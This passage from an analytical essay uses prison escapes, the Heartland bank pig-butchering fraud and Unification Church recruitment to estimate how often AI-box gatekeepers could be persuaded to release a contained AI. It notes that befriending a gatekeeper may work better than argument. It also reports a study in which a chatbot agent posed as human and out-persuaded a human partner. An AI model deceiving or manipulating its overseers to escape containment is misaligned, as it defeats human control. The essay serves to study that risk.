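Bryce Peterson, a researcher interviewed by GPB (2023), says his team found 600 escapes in one year and he would bet the true number is above 1,000. With nearly two million people in custody, 1,000 escapes a year would be about one for every 2,000 prisoners. The Bureau of Justice Statistics gives a higher figure, about 2,000 state and federal inmates in 2013, but The Week notes that this includes people who went missing without leave. Most escapees leave low-security places where they can more or less walk out,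 so they don't need an employee's help.

Figures on staff involvement are even scarcer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Escape Offenses* counts 303 federal escape cases in the 2023 fiscal year, and its later editions count 287 in 2024 and 253 in 2025. No one sentenced for escape in those years received the sentence increase for prison employees and law enforcement officers who help.

None of the 843 cases has a known staff helper, but the figure is less informative than it looks. In 2023, 63 per cent of the cases involved people leaving halfway houses and other places without secure custody. Clinton is a state prison, so its cases normally go to state courts. Federal employees convicted only of offences such as smuggling contraband, to which Mitchell and Palmer also pleaded guilty, would not appear in the escape figures.

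Jeff Mellow, who studies escapes, called staff help "super rare" in a comment quoted by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance (2022). He is very likely right. A reader of datawitch's AI-box account supposed that prisoners nearly always lose, which is also very likely right if winning means getting an employee to help them escape. But nobody knows how many prisoners seriously try, so the case does not support claim B, that most committed people give way in one conversation, and the rarity of such escapes does not refute it.

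Prisoners seem to succeed much more often when they ask for less. Investigators at Clinton found that guards and other staff were smuggling in contraband on a wide scale. Prosecutors charged 44 people, 27 of them corrections officers, in a 2013 racketeering case at Baltimore's city jail. Some of these employees wanted money and needed no persuading, but such cases suggest that a prison's escape record is a poor guide to how often its staff break smaller rules.

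### What the training teaches

Staff in maximum-security prisons learn to keep relationships with inmates professional, reveal no personal details and remember that they are dealing with cunning criminals. Anthony Gangi, who runs such training, told the Press Herald that an inmate's main aim is to make employees forget that he is an inmate. Other experts in the article say that teachers, nurses and workshop instructors find it harder than guards do to keep this distance, because their work involves helping prisoners.

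Like Clorox's rule about checking every caller, this advice doesn't depend on spotting a trick. Mitchell and Palmer had both failed to follow it long before any blades arrived. Even the paintings broke the rule about personal details, since Matt could hardly paint their families without learning something about them.

The experts in the Press Herald article recommend reminders and a workplace where people can admit to a problem, but they cite no comparison between trained and untrained employees that would show whether the training makes staff more likely to refuse. Such a comparison would be difficult because prisons have no record of the approaches their employees turn down.

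The prison department said in June 2016 that it had retrained staff after the escape. In 2017 Denise Prell, who started work at Clinton three months after the escape, had a five-month relationship with a prisoner in the same tailor shop. East Idaho News' *3 years after an illicit relationship led to a riveting escape* describes how the relationship grew from personal conversations and hidden notes to phone calls under a false name, $100 in cash and regular deposits into his prison account.

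Prell almost certainly knew Mitchell's story, because before her own arrest she was picked to assist the actress who played Mitchell in a television series. The Inspector General recommended more training on manipulation, and more guards and cameras in the tailor shops.

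## The bank chief executive who sent his bank's money to scammers

Unlike Joyce Mitchell, who refused the prisoners' last request, Shan Hanes kept granting requests until his bank's board refused to borrow any more money. Hanes was the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State, a small bank in Kansas. Between 30 May and 7 July 2023, he had his staff wire $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency account in his own name, then sent it to scammers he knew only through his phone. Regulators closed the bank on 28 July, and in 2024 a judge sentenced Hanes to 24 years and 5 months in prison for embezzlement.

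Hanes should have been better prepared than most people, since he had been in banking for 30 years and had just chaired the Kansas Bankers Association. He said in a 2022 interview that awareness of cryptocurrency was a top priority for his board (Engen, 2025, *Victim or Perpetrator?*). He had also told a colleague that anyone who used it must have "something they are trying to hide", according to David Yaffe-Bellany's New York Times Magazine article *The Cryptocurrency Scam That Turned a Small Town Against Itself* (2025).

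### His own money, other people's and the bank's

In December 2022 a woman calling herself Bella contacted Hanes on social media. She said her aunt ran a cryptocurrency firm in Australia, and she showed him a website that looked like an investment platform. Soon they were exchanging WhatsApp messages several times a day.

Hanes began with his own money. His lawyer's *Sentencing Memorandum* (Stang, 2024) lists losses of about $60,000 from a daughter's college fund, $35,000 from his bank accounts and more than $100,000 in personal loans. It also includes $964,000 of shares in the bank's holding company, but he may have lost those only because the bank failed.

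He then took money from people who trusted him. According to BankBeat, a banking trade publication that summarised his plea agreement, he took $30,000 from a local church in January 2023. In April he took another $10,000 from the church and $10,000 from an investment club. He repaid both before prosecutors charged him.

Hanes first took church money within about two months of meeting Bella, when his losses were probably still small, so the prospect of profit explains that theft better than desperation does. The dates only partly fit the explanation that he lost his savings and stole to win them back.

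On 17 May he wired $5,000 from the bank. The ten large transfers followed. The table compares them with the bank's daily limit for each sender, which was $5 million until the board cut it to $3 million on 24 June.

| Date in 2023 | Wired that day | Total so far | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | $1.5m | $1.5m | None |
| 31 May | $1.5m | $3.0m | None |
| 2 June (two wires) | $6.7m | $9.7m | $1.7m |
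| 14 June | $10.0m | $19.7m | $5.0m |
| 20 June | $1.4m | $21.1m | None |
| 23 June | $10.3m | $31.4m | $5.3m |
| 27 June | $3.3m | $34.7m | $0.3m |
| 5 July | $8.0m | $42.7m | $5.0m |
| 7 July | $4.4m | $47.1m | $1.4m |

Heartland could not afford this. Its capital in March was $13.7 million, according to Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), the central bank's official inquiry into the failure. So from 14 June, the bank could survive only if some of the money came back. It had owed nothing to other lenders in March, but by late July it had drawn about $24 million from a credit line at another bank and borrowed about $21 million from a federal home loan bank.

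### How a long confidence scheme works

Investigators call this kind of fraud "pig butchering" because the fraudsters fatten the victim before the slaughter. Some researchers find that name degrading and prefer "romance-baiting", although the scam need not involve romance. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, based on interviews with 145 insiders. Most were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia.

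Operators start by sending large numbers of casual messages, such as a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. They ask anyone who answers about work, family and investments, and drop those who have little money or keep expressing doubts. They spend weeks or months building trust with the rest, writing every day, sharing invented life stories and gradually mentioning that they do well from investing. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on these early stages.

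Senior operators then take over and introduce the victim to a fake trading platform. One trafficking survivor said that a copy of such a website cost little more than $200. The victim invests a small sum, sees a profit on the screen and can often withdraw some real money. This is clever because a cautious person would test the platform in just this way.

The operators then press for larger investments. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the platform freezes the account or demands a fee, and the victim has to pay more to get anything back. In court filings quoted in NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency ‘pig butchering’ scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison*, prosecutors describe the same pattern in Hanes's transfers, with a first investment followed by one payment after another to guarantee or unfreeze the earlier ones.

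People often explain such payments by the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to keep spending on something because one has already spent so much. That may well have affected Hanes, but the scheme can work on people who ignore past losses entirely. Suppose the screen shows a balance V, the platform demands a payment c to release it, and the victim thinks the payment will work with probability p. Paying then looks worthwhile whenever:

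p × V > c

On 5 July Hanes believed that about $40 million was waiting for him and that he needed $12 million to release it. On those figures, the payment looked worthwhile if he thought it had more than a 30 per cent chance of working. The balance was only a number on a screen, so the fraudsters could make it as large as they liked.

Hanes also had less and less to lose. Once the bank was insolvent, he faced ruin and probably prison. Losing another few million would hardly make that worse for him, whereas getting the money back might have saved him. His worst error was probably his estimate of p. He kept paying even though each payment that failed to release the money was a reason to expect the next one to fail too.

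In a long investment fraud, each payment gives the victim a reason to make the next. Richard Matt's requests to Joyce Mitchell also grew over time, but her earlier favours did not make the later ones look profitable.

### Who could have stopped the transfers

Heartland had several rules that should have stopped the money. Besides the daily limit, the bank required two employees to process each wire, and staff had to report suspicious activity, including abuse by insiders, to the authorities. Employees followed the two-person rule. But they let through six days of transfers above the limit, and the Federal Reserve OIG found no sign that anyone had considered reporting them, even though the requests named a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient.

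Hanes told his colleagues that he was helping a client. He was their boss, one of the bank's larger shareholders and a prominent man in a town of about 2,000 people. Examiners had described him as a "dominant official" in 2017 and 2022 but did not treat this as a problem, since many small banks have one. According to Engen, the chief financial officer signed off on eight of the wires. This officer also sat on the board and was responsible for reporting suspicious activity, so several of the bank's safeguards depended on one of Hanes's subordinates.

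The second approval added little protection, because both employees worked for the man making the request and had heard the same story from him. No employee is on record as refusing a wire.

The people who refused were outside his chain of command. Early on 5 July Hanes asked Brian Mitchell, a longtime neighbour who farmed and owned a cinema, to lend him $12 million for ten days, and offered him $1 million for it. He showed Mitchell the $40 million balance on his phone. Mitchell said, "You're in a scam," and told him to fly to Hong Kong, where the money supposedly was, and collect a bank cheque. Hanes had $8 million wired that day.

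Brian Mitchell had recognized the fraud in one conversation, perhaps because he had not spent seven months talking to Bella and had no money in the scheme. But his warning did not help Hanes, who had strong reasons to hope it was wrong. It helped the bank only the following week, when an employee told Mitchell that Hanes had been wiring out the bank's money and Mitchell alerted a board member.

Hanes then asked the board to borrow another $18 million, which he said would recover the losses. The directors voted unanimously against it. When one director said he was not comfortable betting the farm, Hanes replied that he had already bet it for him, according to Engen. Hanes had also tried and failed to get a $69 million loan from another bank. The chief financial officer told the Federal Reserve about the transfers on 21 July, two weeks after the last one.

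The Federal Reserve OIG suggests that the bank might have survived if large wires or exceptions to the limit had needed the board's approval. That is plausible but not certain. Jim Tucker, a director, told Engen that when he first heard of an unusually large wire, in early July, it came with a story about helping a young borrower, and it did not occur to him that Hanes might be doing something criminal. The board might have believed the same story and approved the first transfers, but it would have had much more trouble believing it by the fourth or fifth.

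### What Hanes knew

The scammers had invented Bella, her aunt's firm, the trading platform and the $40 million. Hanes told the court that he believed in the deal until January 2024, when he flew to Perth, Australia, to find his partners and nobody was there. By then the bank had been closed for almost six months and he had little to gain from pretending to himself or others, so the trip suggests that his belief was sincere.

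But he knew that the money he was sending belonged to the church, the club and the bank, and he knew the bank's limits. His lies are good evidence that he also knew his staff and friends would object. He gave employees a false reason for the wires and assured Brian Mitchell that no bank money was involved. Kansas prosecutors also accused him of lying about the bank's insurance. McCoy, in *A bank failure shattered trust in this Kansas town*, reports that he allegedly told the board the bank had $100 million of liability cover when it seems to have had $2 million. Stang concedes in the memorandum that being the victim of a fraud does not excuse what his client did.

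Hanes therefore made a mixed release. He knowingly broke his duty, but he did so because of false beliefs about what would follow. He resembles a gatekeeper in an AI-box game who decides to release the AI because he believes its lies about what it will do. His case supports claim A, that a persuader can change the minds of some people who have committed to refusing, at least if a banker's duty to protect the bank's money counts as such a commitment.

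The fraudsters may never have argued against that duty. They had to persuade Hanes that he needed more money, and he could work out where to get it. Nobody has identified the people behind Bella, and it is unclear whether they knew they were receiving a bank's money. A gatekeeper who is ready to rebut every argument for breaking a rule may be less ready for a problem that only breaking the rule seems to solve.

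Hanes may also have been less committed than he seemed. The bank's previous owners became concerned about his loans in 2011 and later dismissed him. His lawyer says the bank was only cutting staff, but Yaffe-Bellany reports that Tina Call, a former director, disputes this. This does not show that he was dishonest before he met Bella, but the investors who then bought the bank and put him back in charge might have asked more questions.

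### How many people fall for fraud

We know about Hanes because he sent the scammers money. Nobody knows how many bankers ignored similar messages, so we cannot tell from his case how often such persuasion works. National statistics give rates, but those rates depend heavily on which people are included.

The US Federal Trade Commission received 2.6 million fraud reports from consumers in 2024. Of the people who made them, 38 per cent had lost money, up from 27 per cent in 2023, and their losses totalled $12.5 billion. The 38 per cent figure does not measure how often attempted frauds succeed, because people who have lost their savings have far more reason to file a report than people who have deleted a suspicious text.

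A survey of the general population avoids that problem. In a Gallup poll in late 2023, 8 per cent of US adults said that a scammer had tricked them into sending money or giving access to a financial account in the past year. That figure counts everyone who was tricked at least once, however many attempts they received. If each adult received 100 attempts a year (an invented number) and everyone were equally susceptible, about one attempt in 1,200 would succeed. The true rates are probably higher, because some victims may be too embarrassed to say they were deceived and others may not know it.

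The best evidence about individual attempts comes from an experiment at Rush University in Chicago, because the researchers recorded what every target did. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes how they contacted 644 people, with an average age of about 85, by letter, email and telephone. They posed as an invented agency, the "U.S. Retirement Protection Task Force", and warned each person of a problem with their government benefits.

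Of the 644 people, 441 (68.5 per cent) did not engage. Another 97 (15.1 per cent) engaged but expressed doubts, and 106 (16.4 per cent) engaged without expressing any. So about one person in six seemed ready to go along with the agency, or 52 per cent of the 203 who engaged. As with the emails at Twente, much of the protection came from people ignoring the stranger. The AI-box rules remove this protection by making the gatekeeper listen for two hours.

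These people had not lost any money, and some would surely have become suspicious if the agency had asked for it. They were also very old and had made no commitment to refuse. The 16 per cent rate is well below the majority that claim B requires, but like the phishing rates, it concerns people who did not recognise what was being attempted.

### Why fraudsters want sceptics to leave early

Some frauds use stories that hardly anyone would believe, such as the email from a Nigerian official who needs help moving a fortune. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an implausible story makes the fraud more profitable. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but replying to the people who answer takes time. The fraudster loses money on everyone who answers and later backs out, and an implausible story discourages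 such people from answering.

In Herley's model, a fraudster approaches N people, of whom a small share d would eventually pay. A share t of these potential victims answer the first message, and each is worth a net gain G. A share f of everyone else also answers, and each of them wastes effort worth C. The expected profit is:

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a fraudster writes to a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay $2,000 each, and every wasted conversation costs $20.

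| | Plausible story | Implausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Potential victims who answer | 50 | 30 |
| Other people who answer | 10,000 | 500 |
| Gain from victims | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of wasted conversations | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit or loss | $100,000 loss | $50,000 profit |
| Share of conversations that succeed | 0.5% | 5.7% |

The implausible story convinces fewer people but makes more money, and it raises the success rate per conversation more than tenfold. The rate rises because the sceptics have left before the conversations begin, so someone who saw only the conversations could easily conclude that the second fraudster was the better persuader. Figures on religious recruits have a similar problem, because the people who reach the later stages have chosen to stay.

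Herley's argument is a mathematical model and does not show that fraudsters chose their stories for this reason. Some may copy an old letter that has worked before. Long investment frauds also open with quite ordinary messages. But the interviews by Gressel and colleagues support the wider point, because the operators deliberately question people to get rid of doubters before spending weeks on a conversation, whereas recipients of the Nigerian email screen themselves.

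An AI in a box cannot drop a stubborn overseer and write to a million other people, as a scammer can. Success rates from fraud may therefore greatly overstate how well the same methods would work on a gatekeeper someone else chose. This matters less if many people can release the AI and it can find out which of them are most receptive.

If the cost of conversation, C, fell close to zero, fraudsters would also have little reason to turn sceptics away and could keep trying to persuade them. Chatbots could lower C that far, though insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper.

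### A week of messages from a human or an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could build trust as well as a person. They told volunteers they were studying how people form relationships online, and asked them to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a human and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent paused before answering, made small typing errors and denied being an AI. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

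On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 46 per cent (ten people) did so for the AI and 18 per cent (four) for the human. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports average trust scores of 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. Only one participant worked out unprompted that one partner was an AI.

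The result on trust is fairly convincing, since chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time. The result on compliance is weaker. With 22 people, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 24 to 68 per cent for the AI and from 5 to 40 per cent for the human. Because every participant dealt with both partners, the right test depends on how many people complied with only one of them. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce such a gap about 3 per cent of the time. If only three of them did, the figure is 7 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

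The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked participants to try an app it said it had written. The researchers varied the requests so that participants would not notice both partners asking for the same thing, but people may be more willing to help a friend with a project than to download a game. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better.

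The experiment also does not show how much the week of conversation contributed, because nobody was asked on the first day for comparison. The participants had agreed to talk to both partners and had no duty to refuse the app, which cost them nothing, but 12 of the 22 still did not install it when the AI asked.

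## Recruitment workshops of the Unification Church

The Unification Church wanted people who came to its residential workshops to give up their jobs or studies, live with other members and work full time for Sun Myung Moon, a Korean preacher whom members believed to be the new Messiah. This was far more than was asked of the volunteers who messaged an AI partner for a week, who were only asked to install a harmless app. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed about 1,000 people who went to workshops in the London area in 1979 and found that some 90 per cent never joined the Church. Many parents and journalists in the 1970s thought that the workshops "brainwashed" young people and that hardly anyone could resist.

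### A weekend with the church

Moon founded the church in Seoul in 1954 and became famous in the West after he moved to the United States in the early 1970s. As Barker (2018) recounts in *The Unification Church*, Moon's Western followers were mostly young, white, well educated and middle class. The public knew them as "Moonies", a name they later resented. People saw them selling things in the street and marrying partners Moon had picked for them, hundreds of couples at a time. In a late-1970s survey that asked just over 1,000 Americans about 155 people, only 3 per cent had not heard of Moon, and only 1 per cent admitted to admiring him.

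Recruits attended a series of workshops before joining the Unification Church. *Book Review & Analysis* (2026), a blogger's critical reading of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, describes a first workshop of about three days, followed by others lasting a week or a month. The church took guests by bus from the city to a house in the country, where they ate, walked, played games, sang and prayed with members and listened to lectures. New members typically lived in a church centre or with a travelling fund-raising team, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society.

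Sexton (1984) reports in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of the same book, that members never left a guest alone and gave guests little time to think. They also withheld important facts about the church and gave guests many compliments. Someone in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as the "beautiful person of the weekend". At Camp K, a workshop site in California, members asked everyone to describe their dreams before breakfast and then explained what the dreams really meant.

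Critics accused the church of keeping guests short of sleep and putting them into trances. Barker saw no sign of this, or of anyone being locked in. The blogger replies that guests in the countryside without a car could not easily leave even if the doors were unlocked, and that a guest who wanted to go home might sensibly wait for the bus. This is a fair point about why people stayed to the end of a workshop, but it doesn't explain why any of them joined afterwards. Because they stayed, most guests probably heard the whole case for joining, as a gatekeeper must under the rules of the AI-box game.

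### How many joined

A member of the church suggested the study to Barker because he was unhappy that scholars relied on newspapers and disaffected former members. Barker (2011) explains in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that the study took about two years to arrange on her terms. She wanted independent funding, which came from a British public research council, and a complete list of British members so she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in church centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups.

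*Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, a collection of sources by the writer Gwern, reproduces a summary of results from Barker's 1989 handbook on new religions. Of 1,000 people the church persuaded to attend an overnight programme in 1979, 90 per cent had no further involvement, 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members in 1981. The other 2 per cent presumably joined for a few days or kept in touch without joining. Sexton gives slightly different figures from the earlier book, with 10 per cent joining for more than a week and 4 per cent working full time for the church two years later.

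*The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006), an economist's article on religious extremism, gives a third version. It says that fewer than 25 per cent of those who attended a two-day retreat joined for more than a week, and that 5 per cent were full-time members after a year. The 5 per cent figure fits the other versions well. The 25 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with them, because a writer would not normally describe 8 or 10 per cent as "fewer than 25". It may leave out people who agreed to come and then stayed away or went home early. The figure of 8 or 10 per cent has better support, because Barker herself has repeated that about 90 per cent did not join.

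The table puts the stages in order, from the first approach to lasting membership.

| Starting from | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People approached in the street | Any | Nobody counted |
| Visitors to a church centre | Members two years later | Fewer than 1 in 200 |
| Visitors to a church centre in 1979 | Members in the mid-1980s | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Workshop guests in 1979 | Joined for more than a week | 8 to 10% |
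| Workshop guests in 1979 | Members two years later | Just under 4% |

From these figures we can roughly estimate how many people dropped out before the workshops. If just under 40 of 1,000 workshop guests were members after two years, and those members made up fewer than one in 200 of all visitors, there must have been more than 7,000 visitors, of whom at most about one in seven went on to a workshop. This assumes that both counts cover the same places and that every lasting member had attended a workshop.

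Barker's handbook says that by the mid-1980s at least 999 of every 1,000 visitors had "succeeded in resisting" the church's techniques. This overstates how many resisted recruitment, because it includes people whom the church persuaded to join and who left after a year or two.

The turnover also explains a quarrel Barker had after she said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain. The chair of FAIR, a British group that opposed the church, protested that he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, since most recruits left within two years.

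Around the same time, Marc Galanter studied 104 potential converts in the United States, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. The agreement is reassuring, but with so few people it can only be approximate. If ten had joined, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the joining rate would run from about 5 to 17 per cent.

Neither study suggests that the church succeeded only with unusually weak people. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986), a survey of the research, reports that psychological tests comparing converts with the general population give little support to that idea. One of Barker's questions did separate members from other people quite well. When she asked what their ideal in life had been when they met the church, members often chose "something", without knowing what. They may have remembered their earlier lives as emptier than they had been, since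 people's accounts of a conversion become more selective over time.

### Friends and strangers

In the early 1960s the church in America was much smaller and had no success with strangers. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark found about a dozen young adults who had moved from Oregon to San Francisco with a missionary, Young Oon Kim. According to Iannaccone, the first three converts were housewives who lived next door to one another, and Kim rented a room from one of them. Some of their husbands joined next, followed by friends from the husbands' work. Kim also tried lectures, press releases, radio advertisements and public meetings, but none of these produced a convert.

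During Lofland and Stark's study, everyone who joined was a friend or relative of a member or had become close friends with one. Many other people spent time with the group and found its ideas interesting but never joined, and nearly all of them had strong ties to outsiders who disapproved. Those who did join were often new to the city and far from their families. Iannaccone states as a law that people almost never convert unless they become more attached to members than to non-members.

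The best-known figures on this point concern Mormons. Stark explains in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that Armand Mauss, a Mormon colleague, gave him data on the results of missionaries' work. Stark and William Bainbridge published the success rates, broken down by how the missionaries had met the person.

| First contact | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Missionaries knock on the door | 0.1% |
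| A Mormon suggests the person, but missionaries do not say who | 7% |
| A Mormon suggests the person, and missionaries say who | 8% |
| A Mormon arranges an appointment | 34% |
| They meet at the home of a Mormon friend or relative | 50% |

Much of the 500-fold difference in success must come from choosing the right people, rather than from friendship making missionaries more persuasive. Missionaries who didn't mention the friend's name still succeeded 70 times as often as they did at random doors, and mentioning it added only one percentage point. Mormons presumably suggested people who already seemed interested, or whom they had already talked to about religion. The people who agreed to meet missionaries in a friend's living room were probably even more interested. Friendship may well have helped too, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

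The Unification Church's workshops tried to turn strangers into friends within days. John Clark, a psychiatrist quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *The Road Not Taken*, thought they worked because members formed one-to-one relationships with guests until refusing the church felt like betraying a friend. The article's example is Eric, a Harvard student who was travelling in San Francisco the summer before his final year and spent two weeks at the church's farm in Boonville, California. He did not want to go back and write his thesis, and recalled that he "wanted a simple answer to life".

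If this is right, an AI that becomes a gatekeeper's friend is more dangerous than one with a clever argument. Outside friends would help protect the gatekeeper, but only if the gatekeeper was allowed to talk to them about the AI.

### The argument over brainwashing

In the 1950s writers began to use "brainwashing" for the methods that Chinese and Korean communists used on prisoners of war, such as hunger, lack of sleep and torture. In the 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others applied the term to the Unification Church and similar groups. The idea led some parents to pay "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their faith.

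Barker's figures are good evidence against the theory those parents had heard, that the church's methods were irresistible and their effects irreversible. 90 per cent of the church's guests went home unconverted, and most converts left of their own accord within two years. Even the prison camps, which used force, converted very few people. Edgar Schein, who studied American prisoners from the Korean War, judged the Chinese programme a relative failure given the effort put into it.

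Critics of the church reply that no serious expert said mind control works on everybody. They compare it to a net that catches some fish even though most slip through. Michael Langone, a psychologist who studied cults, found it remarkable that nearly 4 per cent of guests who started with a single short workshop were still in the church. He compared this with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where only about 1 per cent of the audience came forward when invited, and those who did then went home to their ordinary jobs.

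Langone is right that 4 per cent is a lot when the request is to give up one's career. But the comparison with Graham is poor, because many people in a stadium are already Christians and have nothing to convert to, while the workshop guests had been interested enough to give up a weekend. A better comparison would be with how many people join after a weekend retreat run by an ordinary religious order seeking recruits, but neither side offers that figure.

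Under the net comparison, brainwashing also loses most of what made it frightening. A method that fails with nine guests in ten and loses most of the rest within two years cannot overpower whoever walks in, though it may still be manipulative and do great harm to a few people. Showing that it has some special power over those few would require knowing how many of them would have joined after an ordinary, honest invitation, and nobody ran an experiment to find out.

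Each side had reason to distrust the other's evidence. Supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on former members. In one survey of 426 former members, about 70 per cent had been through deprogramming and 44 per cent came from the Unification Church. In Langone's later survey of some 300, 13 per cent had been deprogrammed and 5 per cent came from the Unification Church. Barker reports that deprogrammed members consistently condemn their old groups more harshly than people who left on their own. Deprogrammers may have taught them to do so, but parents may also have been more likely to hire a deprogrammer when a group was especially bad.

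Benjamin Zablocki, one of the few sociologists to defend the idea of brainwashing, complained in the late 1990s that religious movements had paid for much of his colleagues' research and travel. Barker was one of several prominent scholars who acknowledged accepting such support, though public funds paid for the workshop study. In 1995 she also wrote that scholars sometimes withheld unflattering facts about new religions because they feared that opponents would misuse them. Such sympathies could easily affect a judgement about whether guests were too tired to think clearly, but they are less likely to have affected a count of how many joined.

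### Boonville and the way out

The critics' better argument is that London was the wrong place to study. Boonville was reputed to be more systematic and more successful, and some English members regarded their American counterparts as fanatics. A book review in The New York Review of Books describes a recruit called Chris, who became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. He was soon selling flowers in Berkeley, supposedly for "deprived children". The money went to Moon, a practice the church justified as "heavenly deception".

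Boonville may well have converted more than one guest in ten, but the stories about it come mainly from people who joined, and their critics and families do not say how many guests went home after the weekend. Galanter's American results resembled Barker's, which is evidence against a huge difference between the two countries. However, Galanter studied only 104 people, so the results cannot rule out a much higher rate at one camp.

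In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes spending three days under an assumed identity at an American workshop at Camp K. She arrived on her guard, expecting brainwashing. She did not find it, but she was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her.

The other visitor was a Columbia University student who spent a week at the church's seminary in Barrytown, New York, in 1975 as part of a research project. He already knew and opposed the church's doctrine, and loathed its politics. Yet after two days he was doubting beliefs he had held since he was thirteen, and felt he was about to either give in or break down. Smoking was forbidden, so he crept out of the dormitory at night for cigarettes and met four other men doing the same. They began to share their doubts, which was also forbidden, since guests were supposed to confide only in a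 member assigned to them. Two days later the five openly refused to follow this rule.

When he insisted on leaving at the end of the week, members said they would call him a taxi but didn't. He called one himself, and then his backpack went missing until he threatened to sue. This is one man's memory of events 14 years earlier, but it shows that "free to leave" could mean different things at different sites. His is also the only case here of someone who arrived firmly opposed to the church, and he did not join.

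Zablocki thought that both sides were paying too much attention to recruitment, and he was more interested in what happened when established members wanted to leave. A movement that recruited poorly could still be very good at keeping some of its members. Some groups shunned anyone who left, kept their property, made them give up their parental rights or hinted at worse consequences. Zablocki took these high exit costs as a sign that a group was using psychological coercion to keep control of its members.

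David Bromley, another sociologist who had studied the Unification Church, objected that this version of brainwashing was too vague to test. He also pointed out that such groups generally lose most recruits within two years, and that movements with such different origins were unlikely to have all discovered the same psychological technique at about the same time. The last objection is stronger against explanations based on a secret technique than against those based on exit costs, because a group needs no special knowledge to threaten people with losing their friends.

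Leaving could be hard even though turnover was high. It was probably easiest in the first few months, when most people left. Someone who had spent ten years in the church might have no savings or career, and a spouse and children who were also members. Yet according to Barker, a large majority of even the oldest group of children raised in the church have left.

### Guests compared with gatekeepers

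Few of the guests had resolved not to join, and none had a duty to refuse. The workshops therefore cannot support claim A, which requires a prior commitment to refuse, even though the converts changed their lives a great deal.

The guests who declined are more informative. They had come voluntarily, like the people who answer a fraudster's first message, and many were looking for something to believe in. At 14 waking hours a day, the two days gave recruiters 28 hours with them, seven times the length of the longer of Yudkowsky's first two games. These conditions should have made the guests easier to persuade than a gatekeeper determined to refuse, yet only about one in ten said yes. If a similar rate held for gatekeepers, claim B would be badly wrong, since it says that most of them give way in one conversation.

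The comparison with the AI-box game has an obvious weakness, because guests had to give up their careers to say yes, whereas a player only has to type a few words. Many guests may have found the lectures convincing but been unwilling to make that sacrifice. A person guarding a real and dangerous AI would also have a lot to lose by saying yes, so the workshops may be a better guide to that person's behavior than to that of a player with $20 at stake.

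Like fraudsters, the recruiters did not need to win everyone over. The blogger suggests that they concentrated on guests who suited the group and put less pressure on the rest. If so, some of the 90 per cent were never under much pressure.

The relevant figure for a gatekeeper is the 8 to 10 per cent who joined, not the 4 per cent who were still members two years later. Converts who change their minds can usually leave, even if leaving is difficult, but a gatekeeper who regrets the decision a week later may be unable to contain the AI again. People who joined for only a few days should also count, so the figure could be slightly higher than 8 per cent.

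Sexton reports that 18 per cent of American members did not realise until after they had joined that the group was Moon's church, so their decision was closer to that of a gatekeeper deceived into a release than one who releases knowingly. Members told Galanter that about half of new recruits in the early 1970s had come in through deception. Both figures can be right, because a guest who accepted a dinner invitation under false pretences might learn at the workshop whose church it was and still decide to join.

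Barker also asked the guests who declined why they had done so, but their reasons varied so much that the blogger could draw no definite conclusion. No single defence seems to have emerged that a gatekeeper could copy, although disapproving friends clearly helped in San Francisco, and five smokers at Barrytown served as such friends for one another. Barker similarly noticed that members she lived among in Britain could discuss matters with her that they could hardly raise with each other, since a fellow member might feel obliged to report their doubts to the leaders.

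## Project Alpha and other hoaxes on scientific investigators

Unlike guests at the Unification Church's workshops, scientists who test people claiming psychic powers have a particular duty to be skeptical, because trickery is the obvious alternative explanation for whatever they see. Yet from 1979 two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, posed as psychics at a university laboratory in St. Louis and fooled its director, a physicist, for about two years. James Randi, the stage magician who ran the hoax, had written to the director explaining how to catch people like them.

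### Two conjurors in St. Louis

In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James S. McDonnell gave Washington University $500,000 for five years of psychical research. Peter Phillips, a physics professor, directed the new McDonnell Laboratory and chose to study psychokinesis, the supposed power to move or bend objects by thought. Shaw and Edwards had each written to Randi offering to help him test such researchers, and he had put their letters in a file marked "Alpha", according to IFLScience's *Project Alpha*. They applied to the laboratory separately, without mentioning him.

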